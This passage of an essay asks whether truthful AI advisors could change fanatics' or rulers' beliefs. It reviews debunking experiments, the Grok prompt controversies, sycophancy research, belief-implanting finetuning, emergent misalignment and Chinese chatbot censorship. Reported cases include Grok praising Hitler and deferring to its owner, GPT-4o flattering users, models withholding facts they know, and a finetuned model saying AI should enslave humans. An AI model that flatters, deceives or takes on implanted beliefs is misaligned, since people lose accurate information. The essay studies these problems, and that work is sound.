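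Participants also lost very little by changing their minds. Someone who decides that the moon landings were real may feel a little foolish. A ruler who killed people over a supposed plot, and then decides that there was no plot, has to accept that he killed innocent people and that his officials and enemies may find out. His claim to power may also depend on the plot being real. The experiments' closest measure of such stakes is how important participants said a theory was to their worldview, but a person can call a theory extremely important without having hurt anyone because of it.

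The ruler is also surrounded by people who need him to keep believing. Participants whose friends and family all shared their theory still became less sure of it, and in the 2024 study the change lasted for two months after people returned to their ordinary lives. But unlike those friends, Lysenko and the officials who had helped him get rid of the geneticists had careers that depended on his theory. If a conversation with an AI had made Stalin begin to doubt Lysenko, they would have had good reason to spend the following weeks restoring his confidence.

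A ruler's loyalists can also fabricate evidence. During the purges of the late 1930s, the Soviet secret police tortured people into confessing to invented plots and sent many of the confessions to Stalin. An AI that denied these plots would have had to explain why so many people had admitted to them. It could have pointed out that the confessions contradicted each other, or that some described meetings in places that did not exist. At the Moscow trial of 1936, one defendant said he had met Trotsky's son at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen, which had been demolished in 1917. The court had him shot, and Danish newspapers reported the mistake days later.

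Survey participants are more like a regime's junior officials than its ruler. A police clerk who typed up those confessions, for example, had not invented the plot and had never had to defend it in public. The experiments give some reason to think that a chatbot could have changed his mind if he had talked to it alone at home. But he would have risked his life by telling anyone at work, and even by asking the chatbot about the plot if the secret police could read his conversations.

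## Antisemitic and white nationalist beliefs: what changes when the facts are corrected

Someone who stops believing that Jews secretly run the world may still dislike Jews. The fifth link in the hopeful argument, that a new belief changes what a person does, depends on how often this happens. Most experiments on conspiracy theories can't be used to find out, because they test theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were fake, that don't target a particular group. Theories about Jews are a better test, since researchers can measure the belief and the hostility separately.

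### Correcting claims about Jews

In January 2025 Rabb, Levontin and colleagues surveyed 2,432 American adults for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They asked people to rate six antisemitic claims from 0 to 100. The most popular was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The least popular was that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated, but more than one person in ten rated it above 50. About half, 1,224 people, rated at least one claim above 50 and went on to the experiment.

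As in the earlier experiments, some people discussed the claim they believed most with an AI, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, here working from home. The AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to argue from facts and not to scold. A third group also talked about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The researchers included this group to measure how much people lower their ratings just because they can tell what the researchers want to hear.

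The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The effect was close to that in the original experiments on conspiracy theories, even though these beliefs are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82 to 67, and was 70 about five weeks later. Ratings in the control group had also fallen by then, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect remained.

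The participants' reasons varied widely. Among those who believed that Jews are deliberately changing the ethnic makeup of the United States, 60 percent of the supporting claims were made by only one participant each, so no pamphlet could have answered all of them.

### How far hostility fell

Participants also rated how favorably they saw Jews. On average, the debunking conversation raised this rating by only about one point compared with the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though belief fell by 13 points.

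The average is misleading, though, because only 266 of the 1,224 people rated Jews unfavorably (below 50) in the first place. Among those 266, the conversation raised the rating by 7.3 points compared with the control group, an improvement of about 25 percent. This implies that they started at about 29 and ended at about 37, which is still well on the unfavorable side. Relative to how much people's ratings normally vary, the gain was about 70 percent as large as the fall in belief across the whole sample, which is a lot for eight or ten minutes of argument about facts.

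It is less clear whether the gain lasted. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the immediate change in feeling remained after a month. But when they compared the groups directly at that point, the hostile people who had heard the debunking were not clearly warmer toward Jews than those who had not. The researchers could have missed a small effect because this comparison included so few people.

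Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories help to cause prejudice, because hostile people's feelings toward Jews improved even though the AI had not asked anyone to imagine life as a Jew. They also cite a small British experiment in which people became more prejudiced after reading the false claim that Jews had stayed away from work on September 11. Still, the debunking changed beliefs somewhat less among the participants most like fanatics, those who liked Jews least and the quarter who believed most strongly in the six claims overall.

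Other experiments have also found that opinions change more easily than hostility. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive messages from an AI moderated some people's political views but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their tolerance of opponents. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarized views. Arguing alone moderated the views, but chatbots that also listened attentively did more to reduce hostility toward the other side.

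An AI can also ask people to consider someone else's perspective instead of arguing about facts. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested this on 1,108 Americans in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. Prejudice fell by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, less than a third of the improvement among the hostile participants in the antisemitism study. Contact with a member of the disliked group may reduce prejudice more. According to *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, short, casual exchanges between Hindus and Muslims in India greatly reduced prejudice against Muslims and approval of religious nationalism.

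### How Derek Black left white nationalism

R. Derek Black grew up in one of the leading families of American white nationalism, a movement that wants white people to keep political power and live apart from others. Black's father, a former Klan leader, founded Stormfront, the first white power website. The father's closest friend was David Duke, who ran for office as an open white nationalist. Black was giving national interviews for the cause at age 10 and had become its presumed future leader before leaving for New College of Florida.

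Other students there eventually found out who Black was. Some organized a shutdown of the school to protest racism, and others invited Black to talk. According to Business Insider's *A man who was raised to be a die-hard white supremacist*, a Jewish student began asking Black to Shabbat dinners without expecting to change anyone's mind. The arguments came later, with each side citing studies and statistics.

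In July 2013 Black, then 24, renounced the movement in an email to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups. As SPLC (2013) reported, Black described "a gradual awakening process" and called the arguments for white nationalism "principally flawed". Black also gave a moral reason, saying that the movement was trying to preserve white power at other people's expense.

Black explained the change at more length in a *Time* essay, *I Was a White Nationalist* (2024). Black had learned claims about race, IQ and crime at white nationalist conferences. Black slowly accepted that these claims were false, in dorm rooms, on walks and on long car rides, and had given up the last of them months before the public break. The evidence therefore helped change Black's mind. Eli Saslow, who wrote a book about Black, told VICE that Black read one study after another and was smart enough to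 see where the old reasoning failed.

The friendships had a different effect. People had told Black before that racism was wrong and stupid, and it had made no difference. Now Black was hearing it from people Black cared about, who said that they were being hurt. One friend listened for months, until she could explain Black's beliefs as well as Black could, and still thought they were wrong on every level, so Black could no longer dismiss her as someone who didn't understand. The friends also offered another community, which mattered because leaving the movement meant leaving nearly everyone Black had known since childhood.

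Neither the studies nor the friendships seem to have been enough alone. The studies already existed when Black was giving speeches, and Black kept the ideology for some time after making friends with Jewish students and students of color. Black thinks the friendships had to come first, and writes of others in the movement that "No evidence could reach them", because their identity and community depended on believing. Saslow gives the studies more credit. Black experienced the change firsthand, but people's memories of why they changed their minds are not very reliable, and nobody has collected the stories of white nationalists who went to the same kind of dinners and stayed white nationalists.

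Black's account seems to conflict with the experiments in *Just the Facts*, in which an AI that was friendly but gave no facts persuaded hardly anyone. Both can be true if friendship mainly gets a person to listen, since the survey participants had already agreed to a conversation. Open-mindedness may also matter. In an early version of the same work, Costello and colleagues reported that the AI had larger effects on people who scored high on open-minded thinking. Black arrived at college with a self-image as someone who followed evidence and never rejected a person for who they were, so the friends could appeal to standards Black already had.

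An AI advisor could do some of what these friends did. It could restate a ruler's doctrine as well as the ruler himself, stay patient for years, and find every relevant study. But it isn't one of the people the doctrine hurts, and a ruler who has driven those people out of the country is unlikely to meet them socially. He also can't move to another community, as Black did, and stay in power.

### Values that people refuse to trade

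A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for anything else. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, had suggested that such refusals are partly for show, because people gave way fairly easily when the stakes were high enough. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by surveying people in the middle of a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

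All of the participants opposed compromise on the main issues of the conflict. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who rejected any trade, however much their own people would gain. About 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return, and about 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right to return.

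Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version demanded a painful concession. A second version added a material benefit, and a third added a symbolic concession by the enemy instead. The researchers ran two experiments in each population. These are the deals from one of them:

| Who read the deal | What their side would give up | Money added | Symbolic concession added |
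|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years, from the United States | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years, from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Refusal to recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years, from Israel | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for past wrongs |

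Participants who were not absolutists objected less when the deal included money, as an economist would expect. The absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. They also became angrier when some deals offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect, although the researchers designed it to have no practical value. The settlers' deal, for example, already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians giving up the claim as well made no practical difference. Yet among absolutist settlers, the concession cut the odds of strong support for violence by three quarters. It roughly halved the odds that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack and the odds that students would react with intense anger and disgust. If 20 percent of a group would otherwise react that way, halving the odds lowers the figure to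 about 11 percent. The concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. Ginges and colleagues report less support for violence among settlers and refugees, but only less anger among students.

They also quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologized for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "then we can talk". A later review of this research, *What Sustains Wars*, warns that programs that try to win over committed extremists mainly with rewards or punishments could easily backfire.

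An advisor that offers only facts could run into the same problem. If it truthfully tells a ruler that giving up a holy city would make his people richer and safer, it is describing the kind of benefit that made absolutists angrier. Telling him that the other side is not planning to attack is different, because it corrects a false belief without offering a benefit in exchange for the city. Ginges and colleagues did not test such corrections, so their results give no reason to think that correcting false beliefs backfires.

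An advisor can't apologize on an enemy's behalf, but it could tell the ruler when the enemy had given up something sacred and what the enemy might accept in return. A purely economic analysis would leave this out, because it would count an apology as worth nothing and the hundred years of payments as worth $100 billion.

### Chatbots and people with extremist views

AI has rarely been tried with actual extremists. Blasiak (2026) wrote in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that chatbots remained largely untested for preventing violent extremism. All the practitioners Blasiak consulted thought that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. Some feared that one badly judged message, or the discovery that a helpful "person" was a machine, could permanently put someone off seeking help.

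The most relevant trial involved 52 former members of Islamic State and two allied or related groups in Indonesia and the Philippines. In 2025, as part of their rehabilitation, they could talk to a chatbot called Aldous through WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. Champion (2026), who has worked with people convicted of terrorism in France, describes the trial in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*. 80 percent of the men chose to use the chatbot, although they knew program staff would see everything they wrote. According to the company that makes Aldous, 61 percent showed a lower risk after three months and nobody showed a higher one. A former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with it while resting, as if it were a friend.

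These numbers are weak evidence that the chatbot changed anyone. They come from the company's internal data, and Champion mentions no comparison group. The men were already in rehabilitation programs and had good reason to write what the staff wanted to read. Tracking who returns to violence would not show whether the chatbot worked either, because so few do. In a study Champion cites of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States, only 11 committed any crime after release, and none of those crimes was terrorism. At that rate, about one of the 52 men would reoffend even if the chatbot did nothing.

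For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) sent ten chatbots scripted messages from an imaginary user who was becoming more antisemitic, misogynistic or hostile to migrants, and rated about 1,800 replies. The well-known chatbots gave a high-risk reply about once in thirty messages. Arya, the chatbot from Gab, a company popular with the far right, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Even the well-known chatbots became somewhat less careful as a conversation went on. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down. So an extremist who talks to a chatbot on his own initiative may not get the kind of correction that Rabb and colleagues' participants got from a chatbot instructed to debunk.

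Researchers disagree about whether stronger believers are harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates seemed more open to persuasion, and some people with extreme views held them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. But in *Dialogues on Democracy*, the Republicans who were surest that the 2020 election was stolen changed their minds most, though they also had the most room to change. The results may differ because the election chatbots answered specific factual claims rather than arguing from values. It may also matter whether a person is very sure of one false claim or believes a whole set of them and dislikes the people they are about. In the antisemitism study, the second kind of person resisted more.

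### How close these people come to fanatics

Most participants in the antisemitism study, which included no questions about violence, were far from fanatical. They were fairly sure of their claims, at 82 out of 100 on average, but about four in five did not rate Jews unfavorably.

Black was much closer to being a fanatic, with a complete ideology and a clear enemy, but did not want to hurt anyone and was troubled to learn that the ideology hurt people. The absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza were closer still in some respects, because they refused to compromise whatever they were offered and some supported violence. But nobody tried to correct their factual beliefs. The former Islamic State members had belonged to a violent fanatical movement, but they had left it before they used the chatbot.

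For ordinary Americans with antisemitic beliefs, the evidence therefore supports the fourth link, that people believe a truthful AI. It also gives some support to the fifth link, because hostile people became a little less hostile, though a kinder survey rating is much less than a change in behavior. Black's behavior did change completely, but that took several years and a group of friends. None of these studies shows what a truthful AI would do to a person who has all three traits of a fanatic at once. Its best chance is probably with someone like the 266 hostile participants, who dislikes a group partly because of a claim that nobody has answered for him.

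## Grok: an owner who objects to what the AI says

In the debunking experiments, nobody who controlled the AI objected to what it said. The best-documented example of an owner who objected to an AI's factual answers is Elon Musk, whose company xAI launched the chatbot Grok in 2023 and built it into X, his social network. The case is useful because Musk complained about particular answers in public, and because anyone could read many of the instructions that xAI gave Grok. Musk is not a dictator, and the case doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of his politics.

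Musk says he wants a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and when he objects to an answer, he says it is false. An owner may be right, since every chatbot makes mistakes. But he would use the same methods to correct a real error and to remove a fact he dislikes, so whether the chatbot becomes more accurate depends on his judgment.

### The disputes of 2025

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it after people complained. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that when Fortune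 asked Grok, it answered that Musk does amplify disinformation. The instruction had apparently hidden this answer without changing what the model had learned.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company said that someone had got around its review process, and promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock.

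In mid-June a user asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". But CNN's Gold points out in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government data, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) supports Grok's answer. Within days Musk announced that xAI would use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", then retrain on the result. He asked X users for "divisive facts" to include. Some sent Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

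In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. On July 8, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", attacked a stranger over a Jewish surname, and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". That day xAI deleted the instruction about political incorrectness and stopped Grok from posting text.

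In its apology, xAI blamed a different change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally brought back some old instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep people engaged. These stayed in place for 16 hours, so when someone posted hatred of Jews, Grok continued in the same tone. A week later, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. No outburst on that scale seems to have followed, which fits the company's explanation.

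Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok whether humans should colonize Mars, and it began by searching for Musk's latest posts on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior and thought xAI probably had not intended it. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for the company's or Musk's view because xAI had made it. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. If this explanation is right, Grok deferred to Musk without being ordered to, much as Chinese officials in 1958 guessed what harvest figures Mao wanted to hear.

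### Welcome and unwelcome answers since then

In November 2025 Grok spent a day telling users that Musk was fitter, smarter and better-looking than dozens of history's most accomplished people. Moore, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, reports that it always favored Musk over people such as Albert Einstein and LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to trick it. The next day Grok stopped making such comparisons.

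A year later Grok was still giving answers of both kinds. On November 8, 2026, Musk asked it whether a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade was true, and Grok called it "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted the account's praise of Nazis, and added that Musk had replied to it several times before. Landymore (2026) reports the exchange in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, an article openly hostile to Musk.

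Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, ran a more systematic test in October 2026. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them not to hedge. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports that Grok named a major-party candidate 1,038 times and chose the Republican in 92 percent of those answers, while GPT named one 1,111 times and chose the Democrat in 97 percent.

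The test doesn't show that either model states falsehoods, because choosing a candidate is not a factual question and both companies' ordinary chat apps refused to choose one. GPT also had the stronger lean, although nobody has reported that OpenAI's leaders asked for it.

The test is more informative about how search affects answers. Grok's searches returned posts on X for 41 percent of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The researchers also saw extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests. An owner can therefore influence what an AI says by controlling the text it receives, without changing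 the model.

### Why a prompt is easier to change than a belief

A chatbot acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when the developer has it predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the right word more probable next time. What the model learns about political violence is scattered across these weights, so engineers can't look up a single entry and correct it. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples or ratings, which mostly shape how it answers. The system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's question, and it doesn't change the weights.

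Someone can rewrite that text in minutes. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Afterwards, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main worries (WBUR, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by asking Grok 41 questions from a political survey under the different prompts xAI had used. By July 11, 2025, the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. They had moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to an excerpt quoted by FlowingData (2025), so Musk's control was far from precise. On political violence, Grok had declined in May to answer "without neutral statistics", but under the July 6 prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent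 incidents. The Decoder adds that a business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so xAI's model could still produce the answers that the public version no longer gave.

Changing what the model learned in pretraining is much harder. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration before the edits. It probably did so because it had learned from much the same text as its rivals. Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining Grok to remove everything Musk dislikes would take a lot of time and money and almost certainly make it worse. A model can also infer facts from other facts. If a developer deleted every article comparing left-wing and right-wing violence, a capable model could still work out the comparison from news reports and court records.

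Researchers have found an easier way to change what a model believes. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained a model on large numbers of fake documents that took a false claim for granted. The model came to believe all but the most implausible claims. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tested how robust such beliefs are. Unlike beliefs implanted by a prompt, many survived direct challenges and affected the model's reasoning on related questions. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

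Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge and retrain on it resembles this method on a vast scale. This evidence suggests that a regime could probably make an AI believe that an invented massacre happened. Lysenko's claim that genes do not exist would be harder to implant because it contradicts most of modern biology. A regime that wanted the AI to design medicines would have to keep that biology in the training data.

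### Why a push on one topic affects others

xAI wanted a blunter chatbot and for 16 hours had one that praised Hitler. An experiment on fine-tuning suggests why small changes can have such wide effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the AI did not mention to the user. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a set of selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

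The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, except that the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This model did not become malicious, so the code itself was not the cause. The first model seems to have learned from the code to behave like someone who would secretly harm a user, and such a person would give bad answers on other subjects too.

Something similar may explain Grok's behavior, although xAI changed a prompt rather than the weights. People who boast online about offending the politically correct sometimes also post antisemitic remarks. A model trained on their posts may reproduce the antisemitism even when a developer asks only for bluntness.

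A ruler who trains an AI to recite his racial doctrine could therefore damage the AI in ways he didn't intend. It might insult his allies or give his engineers careless advice. This gives him some reason to leave a truthful AI alone, but perhaps not a lasting one. The result with the security class suggests that a developer could limit the damage by training the model to treat the doctrine as a role. It might then still reason soundly about everything else, and the ruler would have the compartmentalized AI that Althaus and co-authors fear.

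### Flattery that nobody ordered

An AI can also become untruthful because its users prefer it that way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business ideas and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

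OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the good results.

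Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect in training. Suppose that raters choose a welcome answer over an equally well-written unwelcome one 56 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the process multiplies the AI's odds of giving the welcome answer by 1.27 to the power of 1/β, where β is a number the developer chooses to control how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.27 to the tenth power, or about 11. An AI that gave the welcome answer 20 percent of the time before training would then give it almost three quarters of the time afterward.

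Several groups have measured how common sycophancy is. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading chatbots mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. In about 15 percent of cases, the chatbot switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, compared 11 models with human advisors and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted the flattering AI more than a franker one.

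Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them. The agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were very biased. A ruler could make the same mistake, sincerely ordering his engineers to remove the bias from a truthful AI and believing they had succeeded once it agreed with him.

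Developers can reduce sycophancy if they try. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on questions designed to provoke them. But when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Many of them missed its warmth, which is different from flattery, but a company that tracks how many customers leave may find it hard to tell which of the two they miss.

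A regime's raters would have stronger reasons to reward agreement than OpenAI's users did, because every rating would record what they had approved.

### Would the ruler's AI tell him the truth?

Musk's trouble with Grok is encouraging in one respect, because the chatbot still contradicts him even though he owns the company and complained for months. According to an unnamed source cited by Gold, Musk's advisers had told him that Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and he understood this.

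But Musk faced constraints that a dictator could remove. Users of X saw the bad answers within hours and could read the prompts that xAI published. They could also mock Musk and use ChatGPT instead. Other owners may make similar changes more discreetly. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told Axios that companies were already discussing how to adjust their models' answers, and that Musk was unusual only in saying so openly. Some governments set rules for what a chatbot may say, so developers know which answers to remove before any ruler complains.

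The link "the AI tells the truth" is also weaker than an AI's average accuracy suggests. An owner has no reason to interfere with answers about chemistry or train timetables, but he notices those that contradict something he cares about. If he overrules one answer in a thousand, the AI can still be right about nearly all the others. A fanatical ruler would overrule answers about his doctrine.

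## Governments that write doctrine into AI

Elon Musk usually objected to Grok's answers after the public had read them, whereas companies in China have to test a chatbot on political questions before they release it. The results are good evidence of how far a government can control what an AI tells the public, but weaker evidence of what an AI would tell a ruler who wanted the truth for himself.

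### China's rules and the tests behind them

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who offers an AI service to the public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and democracy. The article forbids fake information, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7 requires companies to make their training data more truthful and objective. The measures don't specify what a company should do when a true answer would harm the nation's image.

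Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion or help people mobilize. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions for the assessment, plus a separate set of 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the party.

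Since November 2025 a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set smaller minimum numbers and exact pass marks. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft it. It lists 31 risks, and the first group is violations of socialist core values.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent contain none of the 31 risks |
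| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5 percent |

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". To pass, a company therefore needs a chatbot that discusses the political system in a way officials accept, rather than one that refuses to discuss politics.

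A model that barely passes answers one forbidden question in twenty. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks the same question ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But according to the 2024 report, companies had to cut off a user after three improper questions in a row, which lowers the chance to about 14 percent.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse and what they get wrong

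For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

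The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If they refused more because their developers trained them on Chinese text, which censors have already cleaned, they should have answered much more freely in English. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models behaved more like the American ones, so poor engineering doesn't explain the refusals either. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four that came out before the 2023 measures took effect. Pan and Xu point out that none of this proves that the regulations caused the refusals, though it is hard to think of a better explanation.

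False answers are a bigger problem for users than refusals because they are harder to notice. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by a model that had too little information, but a student who had never heard of Liu would still have no reason to doubt the answer.

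In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave models the same political request several times, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when it concerned China. Their responses also depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government, and they responded cautiously even to requests about peaceful pro-government rallies. When the researchers wrote in Chinese, the models shifted from refusing openly to dodging the question.

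*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots repeated the government's authorized language about the one-party state word for word. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused questions about political figures when researchers asked in Russian.

### Does the model still know?

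Chinese developers also train their models on foreign websites such as Wikipedia to help them compete with American models, as Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*. The models can therefore learn facts that their developers later train them to withhold.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for facts that two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had learned but often misstated. They chose 90 questions that Qwen often answered falsely, on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they had evidently learned the facts. When the researchers asked a model to judge its own answers, it recognized the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Several methods made the models more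 truthful, but none got rid of all the false answers.

Companies also place filters around the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and a user's computer. Some filters blocked the question and others blocked the answer. In some cases the service withdrew an answer after sending nearly all of it to the computer. Woo writes that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own machines.

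A government can therefore have an AI that misleads the public despite containing accurate information. Althaus and co-authors worry about a similar two-faced AI, but theirs would also hide its real reasoning from the ruler. The Chinese models hide facts from the public on behalf of a government that already knows them.

### Why China is not a test of a fanatical ruler

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors do not class today's China as fanatical. They argue that "pragmatic technocracy" long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism, although the party still enforces ideological conformity. They suspect that most party members are careerists, and cite a finding that 40 percent of party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. They consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical.

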